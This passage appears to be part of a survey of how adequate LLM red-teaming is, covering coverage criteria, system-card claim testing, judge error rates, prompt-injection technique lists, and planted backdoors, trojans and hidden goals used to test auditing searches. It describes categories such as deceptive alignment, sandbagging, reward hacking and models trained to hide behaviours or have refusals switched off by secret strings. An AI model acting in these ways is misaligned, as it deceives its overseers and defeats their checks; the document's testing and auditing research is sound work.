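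Even the larger gain may not be due to coverage alone. The unguided program appears to have altered only the starting texts, while the guided one also altered texts it had already changed. Several changes in a row may cause more errors regardless of how the program chooses which texts to alter. The researchers report only one count per method, but such a comparison needs repeated campaigns. Measuring the three criteria also took an extra 265 seconds on classification tasks and more than two hours on generation tasks, and random testing could have used that time to try more inputs.

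### Coverage of safety concepts

Most neurons have little to do with safety, so a criterion that counts them all will respond to any change of subject. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), short for representation-aware coverage criteria, tried to measure only the activity related to harmful requests. The method starts with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts spread evenly over the categories of an existing benchmark.

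The model turns each prompt into hidden states, long lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. The researchers take these from four middle layers and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the calibration prompts differ most. They keep 64 directions and treat each as a safety concept. For a new prompt x with hidden state h(x), the activation of concept j is

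f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ),

where v_j is the direction and μ is the average hidden state of the calibration prompts. With only two numbers per hidden state, suppose that μ is (1, 2), v_j is (0.6, 0.8) and h(x) is (6, 7). The difference is (5, 5), and the activation is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. The usual threshold is 5, so this prompt covers the concept.

Three of the six criteria measure concepts separately. One counts the concepts that exceed the threshold on at least one test, and another counts those that rank among the two strongest for a prompt. The third divides each concept's range into ten sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. The other three criteria measure combinations of concepts. One counts the pairs that a single prompt activates together, out of 2,016 possible pairs. The other two group the calibration prompts into 32 clusters. One of these counts the clusters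 that the tests reach, and the other counts the clusters with a test far from their centre.

Wei and colleagues wanted paraphrases and harmless prompts to add little coverage, and successful jailbreaks to add more than other harmful prompts. They tested this on three models with about 7 billion parameters each, using two benchmarks of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench. The table shows the average change in coverage after they added prompts of each kind to a base set. The RACC columns average its six criteria, and the neuron columns average five older ones.

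| Added prompts | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Paraphrases | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

RACC and the neuron criteria differed most clearly on harmless prompts, which raised the neuron scores far more than jailbreaks did. RACC also tracked variety better. When 100 prompts covered ten categories of harm instead of two, its combined score rose by 52%, while the neuron score rose by 1%. In another test, each method chose half of the prompts from a pool in which half were paraphrases and harmless prompts. On SorryBench, about 70% of the prompts that RACC chose were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron criteria and about 50% expected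 from random choice.

The comparison favours RACC in one respect, because the older criteria are designed to reward variety of any kind, which harmless prompts do add. The average across the neuron criteria also combines measures that aren't comparable, since plain neuron coverage was already at about 99% and barely moved, while other criteria count patterns and have no similar ceiling.

The evidence that jailbreaks add more RACC coverage than further ordinary harmful prompts is less secure. Wei and colleagues checked whether their results depended on particular settings by trying three values of each criterion's main parameter on one model, Vicuna. They write that jailbreaks consistently added more coverage. But on SorryBench, jailbreaks added less in 13 of the 18 combinations of criterion and value, and more in only three.

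### The calibration set decides which dangers count

The calibration and test sets shared no prompts but came from the same benchmark, so a useful prompt in these experiments was one that resembled the calibration prompts in subject and style. In one experiment, Wei and colleagues built the calibration set from only two of ORBench's ten categories, then measured three sets of 100 harmful prompts. Compared with the set from the same two categories, the combined score was 10% lower for the set with one different category and 25% lower for the set with two.

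They present this as evidence that RACC measures the intended concepts. It is also evidence of circularity, since the third set scored lower only because its dangers were missing from the calibration set. If a team calibrates on fraud and weapons, its tests could reach full coverage without a single prompt about self-harm, because there may be no direction for self-harm.

Prompts from two categories outside the calibration list still earned about three-quarters of the score, so a high score doesn't establish that the team tested even the categories it calibrated on.

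This may be partly because the directions describe topics and style as well as danger. Subtracting the average hidden state removes whatever all the calibration prompts share, which may include their harmfulness. The remaining directions describe how harmful prompts differ from one another. On Vicuna, the test prompt that increased coverage of concept pairs the most was a harmless question about how the model protects user data from hackers.

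A team can measure the problem by leaving a category out of the calibration set and checking whether prompts from that category still add coverage. This works only for dangers the team has thought of, so someone must still decide which dangers to list, as with coverage of stated safety claims.

### Using internal coverage to decide when to stop

Internal coverage is most useful as a reason to continue testing. If a campaign finds no failures but has reached few of the calibration clusters, it provides little evidence about prompts in the others. If coverage levels off early while the search keeps sending queries, the tester should restart from different prompts. A tester can also use coverage to choose between two test sets of equal size or to remove near-duplicates before generating the model's answers.

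A coverage score alone isn't enough reason to stop testing. Plain neuron coverage can be near 100% before a search begins, so a stopping rule based on it would end some campaigns immediately. Finer criteria leave more room for the score to rise, but no study discussed here links a particular score to a failure rate. So a team that reports 90% coverage and no failures can't use the 90% to put a bound on the remaining risk.

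RACC's score also doesn't depend on the model's answers, because RACC computes it from the hidden states that the prompt produces. One run therefore gives practically the same coverage as 100, even though a single run can easily miss a rare failure. Coverage also stays the same if a judge misses every failure. The tester still needs repeated runs and a measured error rate for the judge.

A team must also measure coverage on the system it is testing. If it feeds prompts directly to the model, it may count prompts that the product's input filter would block. Coverage also depends on the weights, so the team has to measure an old test set's coverage again after retraining, as Weyuker's antiextensionality axiom suggests.

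Computing these scores requires the model's weights, or at least access to its activations, so only developers, auditors with special access and people testing open-weight models can do it. An outside tester who sees only a product's text could run the same prompts on an open model, but this would measure coverage of that model, not of the product. Some criteria are impractical even with full access. Boundary and k-multisection coverage require each neuron's activation range on the training data, and Zhou and colleagues ruled them out for large models because running all that data would take too long. They needed 5.2 terabytes to store the hidden states for 8,000 queries. RACC needs far less computation, but Wei and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 13 billion parameters.

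## Audits of which attack types and stated safety claims get tested

Testers who can't see inside a model can still measure coverage against a written list. The list might name kinds of harm, attack techniques, or the developer's published claims about the model. The coverage score then depends on what the list includes as well as on the tests.

*Software Testing of Generative AI Systems* (Aleti, 2023) describes earlier studies of self-driving car testing that listed driving scenarios, such as lane changes, overtaking and emergency braking, and used the list to judge a set of tests. Aleti called test adequacy for generative AI an open problem.

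Running many tests doesn't guarantee coverage. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks under the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to assess. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or automating AI research, so these six benchmarks can't support a claim about loss of control. More than half of the questions came from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so the result doesn't show whether other benchmarks test for it.

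### From a system card to a set of prompts

A developer's own documents provide a more specific list of what to test. In October 2026, *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* introduced LEST, a procedure that takes safety claims from a system card (the report a developer publishes about a model) and searches for prompts that test them. The paper applied LEST to the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in three areas: mental health and self-harm, violent and other harmful content, and fairness and bias.

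Software extracted 178 candidate statements, and three researchers decided by majority vote that 56 of them were safety claims. They found that outsiders could test 29 of these just by sending prompts. Of the other 27 claims, 18 concerned internal behaviour or an evaluation that outsiders can't repeat, six concerned one component in isolation, and three could not be settled by any prompt. Outsiders could test 20 of the 31 claims about Claude but only 9 of the 25 about GPT-5.5.

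The researchers chose 97 test prompts from SORRY-Bench, an existing benchmark of harmful requests. For each testable claim, they looked at every request in the same area and judged whether the model's answer would be evidence about that claim. A request for praise of extreme dieting, for example, concerns mental health but doesn't test a claim that the model refers people in crisis to a helpline. A claim counted as covered if at least two of the three researchers agreed that at least one request tested it. By this rule, the benchmark covered 17 of the 29 claims.

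The researchers also had to decide what would count against each claim. LEST searches for cases in which a model refuses a request but complies with a reworded version. Such a case contradicts a claim that the model refuses requests of that kind, but is consistent with a card's statement that the model occasionally complies with extreme misuse. The researchers judged that it would count against 11 claims, nine of which the benchmark covered. They often disagreed in these judgments, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46, compared with 0.64 for matching claims to prompts (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Another team might therefore get different coverage from the same documents.

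### From 312 apparent failures to 19

LEST rewords requests with seven mutation operators. They replace words with near-synonyms, insert an adjective or adverb, delete one, change the first person to the third, change the third person to the first, paraphrase the request, or swap one identity group for another. LEST applies them at random, often several in a row, and discards results that fail automatic checks of grammar, naturalness and meaning. It doesn't use the model's answers to choose rewordings, so this is random testing rather than guided search.

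The final set had 1,836 reworded prompts. Its size depended heavily on how different the researchers required the prompts to be. Their chosen setting kept rewordings of 87 of the 97 requests, and a final filter then removed 13 prompts. The strictest setting they tried would have kept only 205 prompts, from 48 requests.

Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests. On the reworded ones, a majority vote of three automatic judges flagged 312 changes from refusal to compliance. The researchers checked all 312 by hand and confirmed 19. In 159 cases, the rewording had lost the harmful intent. In another 94, the intent had survived or was unclear, but the answer didn't really comply.

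In a sample of 150 reworded prompts, 89% had kept the harmful intent, compared with 28% of the flagged ones. This is a selection effect, because a model will usually answer a request that has become harmless, and the judges then record a change from refusal to compliance. A small share of rewordings that lose the harmful intent can therefore make up most of the apparent failures, so testers need to check the failing prompts and not just a general sample.

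The 19 confirmed failures came from 3,417 tests, a rate of about 0.6%, counting only prompts whose original version the model had refused. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers read only the flagged cases and would not have seen failures that the judges missed.

### What the contradicted claims rest on

The confirmed failures contradicted six of the nine covered claims for which refusal was the right test. Four of those six claims concern Claude and mental health, where the researchers confirmed only one failure, so the evidence against all four is a single reworded prompt.

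A fifth counterexample, a list of slurs, depends on how one reads a sentence about Claude's results on a question-answering test of bias. The sentence ends with the claim that the model's behaviour does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs, which the researchers took as a general claim.

At least ten of the 19 confirmed failures contradicted none of the covered claims. Six involved harmful or violent content on Claude and contradicted neither of the two covered claims there. The other four concerned fairness on GPT-5.5, for which the researchers had found no fairness claims. A developer that claims less gives testers less to contradict, so the number of contradicted claims is a poor way to compare developers.

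### Why "no counterexample observed" doesn't mean "verified"

The 56 claims ended up in five groups.

| Result | Claims |
|---|---|
| Prompts can't test the claim | 27 |
| Prompts could test it, but none in the benchmark did | 12 |
| The benchmark covered it, but refusal was the wrong test | 8 |
| Tested, and contradicted | 6 |
| Tested, with no counterexample observed | 3 |

Fifty claims had no observed counterexample, but only three had been tested in a way that could have produced one. Even for those three, *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* reports "no counterexample observed" rather than "verified". A claim that a model refuses a certain kind of request covers every possible wording, but the tests used only rewordings of a limited set of requests, seven operators and no system prompt. Other wordings or settings might produce a failure.

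The developer's next step also depends on which group a claim is in. A claim in the second group needs a prompt that tests it, one in the third needs a different oracle, and one in the last needs a stronger search.

Testers can avoid the second group by writing new prompts for each claim. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had a language model write prompts for all 118 statements in behaviour guidelines from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and kept 20 for each. When each developer's own model judged the answers, Anthropic's model followed its developer's guidelines in about 82% of tests, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. These figures don't estimate how often the models break the guidelines in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts meant to draw a range of good and bad answers.

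Complete coverage also didn't make the verdicts reliable. Under one OpenAI guideline, the model should respond to danger with a disclaimer and generic advice. The judges applied this literally and marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, although that could save a life. Ahmed and colleagues blame the guideline's wording.

### Making coverage a condition of the search

A search can also take coverage into account while it runs. In December 2025, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, proposed an evolutionary search that looks for severe failures under three constraints: a maximum number of prompts, a minimum diversity and a minimum coverage of harm categories. (This is a different group from the one that developed RACC.)

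Their list has six categories:

- *reward hacking*, or satisfying a stated metric without doing the task
- *deceptive alignment*, or hiding aims and behaving differently when unobserved
- *data exfiltration*, or disclosing private information
- *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming
- inappropriate use of tools
- *chain-of-thought manipulation*, or giving plausible but misleading reasoning.

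A category counts as covered when at least one prompt gets a failure score above that category's threshold:

coverage = (categories with a score above the threshold) / 6.

The search required at least 0.8, meaning five categories, since four would give only 0.67. Wei and colleagues also measured how many failures the search found per hour, how severe they were, how often they recurred, how much they differed from known ones, and how many were false alarms.

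On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the full search found 47 confirmed failures across all six categories. Without the coverage constraint it found 44, but in only two categories. Without the diversity constraint it found 39, in four categories. With only one count per setting, the difference between 47 and 44 could easily be chance. The drop from six categories to two is more striking, but it also needs to be replicated.

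This constraint is useful for steering a search but not for deciding when to stop. A category counts only after the search finds a failure in it, so no test set can satisfy the constraint for a model that fails in four categories or fewer. This violates Weyuker's applicability axiom. A tester who finds no failures must instead report which categories the search tried and how many tests each received.

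One failure is also enough to cover a category, whatever else belongs in it. Wei and colleagues describe a case under data exfiltration in which the model invented realistic personal details. A search could cover the category with that failure alone, without testing whether the model reveals real people's data. The list of six categories has none for self-harm or for instructions that help someone hurt others, so a score of six out of six doesn't measure either.

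### Equal success rates with unequal coverage

Testers can also list attack techniques. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, did this for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user. They sorted attacks by how the text is constructed into six classes, each with narrower techniques. Widely used benchmarks for agents tested only part of the list, and attackers who could adapt to a live defence favoured classes that the benchmarks underrepresented.

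In November 2026, Damianakis and Psounis argued in *AUTOPI* that evaluations should report technique coverage as well as attack success rate, because automated testers that aim only for success tend to settle on a few techniques.

Suppose two campaigns test the same model with 200 prompts each, and a list contains ten techniques. The table gives failures out of tests.

| Technique | Campaign A | Campaign B |
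|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 100 | 2 of 20 |
| 2 | 10 of 100 | 2 of 20 |
| 3 | not tried | 6 of 20 |
| 4 | not tried | 6 of 20 |
| 5 | not tried | 4 of 20 |
| 6 to 10 | not tried | 0 of 20 each |
| Total | 20 of 200 | 20 of 200 |

Both campaigns have a success rate of 10%. Campaign A tried two of the ten techniques, and both worked. Campaign B tried all ten, and five worked, including three that succeed more often than the two A used. If the developers block techniques 1 and 2 completely, a rerun of A will find no failures, while a rerun of B should still find about 16.

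B's report should give both coverage figures, ten techniques tried and five successful. The number of successful techniques shows how many kinds of repair the model needs. The number tried matters for a null result, but it is weak evidence about techniques 6 to 10, since 20 independent clean tests still allow a failure rate of up to 13.9%. Campaign A measures the failure rates of techniques 1 and 2 much more precisely, with 100 tests rather than 20.

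### Omissions, thin tests and ageing lists

The most serious objection to any list is that it omits what its compilers didn't think of. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only known risks, with triggers chosen in advance, while only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) relays the criticism that developers' lists of harms miss those that users would name, and that popular lists are too general to apply in a particular setting.

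A written list makes some gaps in testing visible, which is a partial defense of using lists. A reader of the LEST results can trace each confirmed failure back to a prompt and a claim, and can see which 12 testable claims the benchmark missed. An overall success rate doesn't provide this information. But a coverage score only shows which listed items lack tests, and can't identify items missing from the list. Benchmark authors could help by stating what they leave out, which only 72 of the 210 in the review did.

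Involving other people can help find the missing items. Kennedy and colleagues describe public testing exercises, including one across nine countries to look for bias in different languages and cultures. In another, testers looked for failures in six risk categories and judged how useful the list of categories was.

Aleti suggests a way to look for gaps in testing that nobody has named yet. The method describes each test by measurable features, places all the tests on a two-dimensional map, and estimates a boundary around the region where tests could lie. Empty areas inside the boundary show where tests are missing. When Aleti wrote, researchers had tried this on self-driving cars but not on generative AI. Someone would still have to choose the features for a language model, and the map would not show missing tests for a danger that those features don't capture.

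A second objection is that one prompt is too few to test an item well. An item can count as covered while its failure rate is still almost unknown, as with the three-prompt cells in *ASTRAL*. A coverage report should therefore give the number of tests for each item and highlight the smallest, because an average doesn't show whether some items were tested only once.

Counting every item equally can also mislead. Yu and colleagues cite estimates from a collection of real chatbot conversations in which sexual content made up 5.9% of queries and self-harm 0.05%. A list of harm categories would count each as one item, even though sexual content is over a hundred times as common. Weighting the items by frequency alone doesn't work either, because a rare failure involving self-harm may be far worse than a common one involving sexual content.

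Lists of attack types also become outdated. A campaign that covers 24 of 30 known techniques has 80% coverage, but this falls to 60% when researchers add ten new techniques, even though neither the tests nor the model has changed. Damianakis and Psounis accept this and treat their list as a living document with explicit rules for adding and removing classes. They present its completeness as a hypothesis that a new kind of attack could refute. Scores based on different versions of a list aren't comparable, so each score needs to be reported with the version used. Lists of claims have to change even more often, because each new model may come with a new system card.

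Confirmed failures that match no item on a list are the best guide to revising it. In the LEST study, these would include the ten failures that contradicted no covered claim. If three of a campaign's 40 confirmed failures match no item, the list is incomplete, whatever the coverage score. But a search that builds all its prompts from the listed items will rarely find such failures, so some of the budget should go to prompts written without the list.

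## Checks of the judge and the search against known answers

A test set can cover every item on a list and still prove little if the judge mislabels the answers or the search never reaches the failures. A claim of adequacy therefore requires knowing how often the judge is wrong and how often the search misses a failure that exists. For example, testers can check the judge against answers that people have labelled by hand, and run the search on models that contain a known failure.

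### The share of reported failures that are real

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of other answers that it flags. Its *precision* is the share of flagged answers that are real failures. If a share π of all answers are real failures, then

precision = π × sensitivity / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate].

*Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to simple judges that look for telltale phrases. It puts their sensitivity at about 90% and their false-alarm rate at about 30%, and assumes that 5% of attempts succeed. Of 1,000 attempts, 50 then succeed, and the judge flags 45 of them. It also flags 285 of the other 950, so only 45 of the 330 flagged answers (14%) are real failures. The rates are rough, but they fit what the researchers saw when they read the jailbreaks reported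 by a red-teaming tool. Most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. Precision was even lower in the LEST study, where only 19 of 312 flagged answers were real failures.

A second judge that checks only the flagged answers can raise precision to 57% if it has a sensitivity of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, because it keeps about 38 of the 45 real failures and 29 of the 285 false alarms. This assumes that the two judges make their mistakes independently. Two judges that use the same model with different prompts tend to make mistakes on the same answers, and if they always do, the second judge adds nothing. Even when the errors are independent, the pair catches 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5% of real failures, so the share missed rises from 10% to 23.5%.

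### Search selects for the judge's mistakes

Even a low false-alarm rate per answer can be serious over a whole campaign. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and the model never fails. A campaign of 1,000 independent prompts still has a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

A guided search can add to the problem because it builds new prompts from those that scored well. In the example with 330 flagged answers, 86% are false alarms, so if the search picks parents at random from the flagged prompts, about 86% of those parents will be false alarms too. Suppose a variant of a false alarm sets off another false alarm 80% of the time, because the model gives much the same reply, while a variant of a real failure fails again only 50% of the time. Ignoring any other flags, precision falls from 14% to 9% in the next generation and 6% in the one after. The flagged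 share of tests rises from 33% to over 75%, so the search appears to be getting better at finding failures. Precision would rise if real failures were easier to repeat than false alarms, but a tester can't know which case applies without reading a sample of flagged answers from late in the campaign.

Some attacks may cause such mistakes directly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, cite research in which nonsensical replies caused false positives in widely used judges. They suggest that these errors may account for part of the success rates of attack methods based on garbled text. Using a different judge for the final verdict removes these cases only if that judge doesn't share the first one's weakness.

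### Missed failures and the null result

A person who reads the flagged answers can remove the false alarms, though this takes time. Usually nobody reads the answers that the judge passes. In the example with 1,000 attempts, the judge passes 670 answers, five of which are real failures. Someone who reads 100 of the 670 at random has a 44% chance of seeing none of the five.

A null result contains no reported failures, so its strength depends on the judge's sensitivity rather than its precision. A tester corrects the zero-failure bound by dividing it by the sensitivity. For 520 clean prompts, the bound rises from 0.57% to 0.64% with a sensitivity of 90%, and to 0.75% with the pair of judges. Adding the second judge therefore makes reported failures more credible but weakens a null result.

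Testers can measure the judge's sensitivity by giving it answers that people have confirmed as failures. If it flags all 59 answers in a sample of 59, its miss rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, provided those answers resemble the failures the search will elicit.

Software can also hide successful attacks before any judge assesses them. Noumi and colleagues found that PyRIT, a red-teaming tool, records an attempt as unsuccessful when it can't score the answer, for example because the call failed or the provider blocked the response. If this happens to 30% of successful attacks, a judge with a sensitivity of 90% has an effective sensitivity of 63%. The researchers expect successful attacks to be affected most, since a provider is more likely to block an answer when the attack was working. They recommend adding "unscoreable" as a third verdict. A report of no successful attacks in 1,000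 attempts is much weaker if 80 of the answers were unscoreable.

### Judges tested on deliberately wrong answers

A judge can also wrongly flag an answer that sounds harmful but contains false information. To measure this error, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 154 answers in which models pretended to comply but deliberately gave false information instead of refusing. They compared five existing judging methods with a new one, SEAV, all running on the same Gemini model.

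SEAV splits an answer into steps and checks each against web search results. It then identifies which steps depend on others, checks whether they are in the right order, and gives a final score from 0 to 1. A score above 0.25 counts as a jailbreak. Among the older methods, StrongREJECT scores an answer against a rubric, and JADES breaks the request into weighted sub-questions. Precision and sensitivity were measured on a separate set of 262 human-labelled answers.

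| Judge | Deliberately wrong answers counted as jailbreaks | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 57.8% | 93.6% | 75.9% |
| Language model with web search | 57.1% | 91.8% | 76.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% | 84.7% | 100.0% |
| JADES | 79.2% | 90.5% | 65.0% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% | 90.3% | 71.8% |
| SEAV | 42.2% | 85.7% | 97.4% |

Which judge is best depends on the claim. StrongREJECT accepted nearly all the wrong answers but missed none of the jailbreaks that people had labelled, so it would give the strongest null result of the six judges. JADES missed more than a third of those jailbreaks. SEAV was almost as sensitive as StrongREJECT and accepted far fewer wrong answers.

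Nobody checked that each of the 154 answers was wrong, so some of the apparent mistakes may be correct verdicts. SEAV's figure also depends heavily on the model it runs on. Replacing Gemini with GLM-5 cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from about 42% to 18%, although the paper's abstract describes the results as stable across the models tested.

Wu and colleagues then rescored answers that four benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. SEAV rejected 51.0% of 51 answers from JailbreakBench, 34.7% of 49 from WildGuardMix and 22.1% of 68 from GPTFuzz, but none of 77 from JailbreakQR. No independent expert settled these disagreements. They arise partly because SEAV counts an answer as a success only if it would work. A model should refuse some requests, such as those about weapons of mass destruction, and even a useless answer to one of these is a failure. If SEAV finds nothing,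 the tester can say that no workable harmful answer turned up, but not that the model refused.

### When attack success rates can be compared

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each measures its quantity accurately. One published comparison gave two jailbreak methods success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. For each request, the method with the higher rate drew 392 responses and submitted the most promising one, while the other method drew only one response. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

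Unequal judge errors can spoil a comparison even when the number of attempts is the same. If a model truly fails on a share α of attempts, the expected reported rate is

α × sensitivity + (1 − α) × false-alarm rate.

In an example from the paper, two systems both fail on half of all attempts, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The expected success rates based on its verdicts are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 16% on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second. Testers who know these rates can recover the true success rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the reported rate and dividing by the difference between sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Here (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 both equal 0.5.

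Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method. The same applies to a model before and after retraining. If the retrained model words its harmful answers in a way that the judge recognises less often, the measured attack success rate will fall even though the model is no safer.

The rate is also meaningful only if the prompts are harmful. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of ten requests about politics, only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if the model had answered it.

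### Planting faults to test the search

Mutation testing, which Richard Lipton proposed in 1971, measures how many planted faults a set of tests catches. Suppose a program should output 1 when a and b are both true, and 0 otherwise. A tester makes a mutant by changing "and" to "or". A test where both inputs are true gives 1 in either version, so it misses the fault. A test where a is true and b is false gives 0 in the original and 1 in the mutant, so it catches the fault. The *mutation score* is the number of mutants caught divided by the number planted.

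A test catches a mutant only if it runs the altered code, the alteration changes the program's internal state, and the change reaches an output that someone checks. Similarly, a planted failure in a language model is recovered only if the search produces an input that can trigger the behaviour, the model shows it in that run, and the judge recognises it. The recovery rate therefore measures the search and the judge together. If a search draws out 60% of planted failures and the judge recognises 90% of those, the recovery rate is 54%.

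Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can catch them, and counting them makes the tests look worse than they are. Counting a behaviour that a model failed to learn would likewise lower the recovery rate and make the search look worse than it is. The testers can check for this before the search begins, because they know what should trigger the behaviour.

Testers can also plant faults in answers to check a judge. Wu and colleagues took 137 how-to guides and put the steps in an order that should not work. Of the guides each judge had accepted in their original order, StrongREJECT changed its verdict on 1.5% and SEAV on 61.0%. SEAV also changed its verdict on 9.6% when the new order was still workable.

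Mutation testing rests on two assumptions. The *competent programmer hypothesis* holds that programs are nearly correct, so real faults are small. The *coupling effect* holds that tests that catch simple faults will also catch most complicated ones. The experiment by Chen and colleagues on real Java faults gives this some support. It shows that planted faults help a tester choose tests, but it doesn't show that a test set that catches 80% of planted faults will catch 80% of real ones. The assumptions are harder to apply to language models, because nobody writes the weights by hand and a failure may come from many small influences in training.

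### How many planted behaviours testers recover

In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, the organisers trained a model to produce 100 harmful texts, with ten secret triggers for each. Entrants received all the texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning entry scored 0.99 out of 1 for making the model produce the required texts. It scored 0.17 for similarity to the planted triggers, about the same as randomly sampled sentences, which score between 0.14 and 0.17. A participant later expressed doubt, in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), that such methods are suitable for reliable audits.

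The winning search almost always found a way to cause the failure, but not the way the organisers had planted. A team that blocked only the inputs the search found would have left the planted triggers working. This also complicates the use of positive controls, because a search can succeed on a control through a weakness that existed before the failure was planted. Running the same search on a copy of the model without the planted failure would reveal such a weakness.

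A 2024 competition, described in *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024), gave entrants five models, each with a backdoor, a different secret string that switched off its refusals. It received 12 valid entries. One team found one string exactly and all but the last character of another. The third-placed team, which used a genetic search, found none of the five strings exactly, but on four of the models its own strings made the answers much more harmful, according to the scoring model. Conditions were favourable for a search because the organisers had made the backdoors deliberately strong and published hints, and because the top two teams compared the five models with one another, which testers of a single product can't do.

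Entrants in both contests knew what kind of failure to look for, but auditors of a model with a hidden goal have to work that out for themselves. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes a language-model agent that investigated a model with a planted goal and identified the goal in 13% of runs. Combining the findings of many parallel runs raised this to 42%. With a 13% success rate, just four independent runs would have a 43% chance of including at least one correct answer, so the extra runs added less than their number suggests. The agents tended to stick to early hypotheses, which may have led many of them to the same wrong answers.

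Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the largest set of controls. They trained 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The four differed in how the model learned the behaviour and how it learned not to admit to it. The researchers confirmed that every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model in 16 runs with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

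With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Averaged over the tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of training to 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The researchers had tuned their tools on 12 of the models, whose behaviours also appear in the results, so the figures for the best tools may be somewhat high. The agent was allowed ten guesses, so the success rate measures only sensitivity. An auditor of a real model would not know which guess, if any, was right.

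It may also be possible to recover such behaviours without prompt search. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a small amount of extra training on a fixed dataset can bring out hidden behaviours even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers them. So far this has worked in controlled settings, and nobody has properly compared it with other audit methods.

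### From planted failures to natural ones

None of these studies measured how well the same search recovers planted and natural failures in the same model, so the link between the two rates is an assumption. Planted failures may be easier to find. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of its internal activity, whereas a natural failure may be more diffuse. But their models had also learned to resist questioning, which could make the planted failures harder to find than many natural ones. For the same 14 behaviours, the recovery rate more than halved between the easiest and hardest types of training. A recovery rate measured on one kind of planted failure is therefore a poor predictor of the rate even for other planted failures.

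In 2020, the American intelligence research agency IARPA began a programme on planted faults, called trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) found that models can develop similar weaknesses on their own by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Some detection methods also helped to find these natural weaknesses, which is modest evidence that skill at finding planted faults carries over to natural ones. However, methods that worked on one type of AI, such as image recognition, often failed on another. Developers who tried to remove a trojan also couldn't be certain that they had succeeded.

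A team can avoid part of the problem by using natural failures as controls. If users found a failure in an earlier version of the model, the team can run the search on that version and check whether it finds the same failure. The people who design the search must not know about the failure beforehand, or the control will be too easy. These controls are still biased towards failures that somebody noticed.

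### The recovery rate in a statement about a null result

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that risks aren't necessarily low when red-teaming finds none. A recovery rate shows how much a particular null result should lower the estimated risk. Let r be the probability that one campaign, including its judge, reports a failure of a given kind if the model has one. If people remove all false alarms, a null result multiplies the odds that the model has such a failure by 1 − r, which is Kaur's likelihood ratio with no false successes.

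Suppose a team runs its search on 20 models with planted failures and finds the failure in 12 of them, so r is about 60%. It then runs the same search with the same budget on the real target and finds nothing. If the team had thought it equally likely that the target did or didn't have such a failure, it should now put the probability of one at 0.4/1.4, or 29%. With only 20 models, the 95% interval for r runs from 36% to 81%, so that probability could be anywhere from 16% to 39%.

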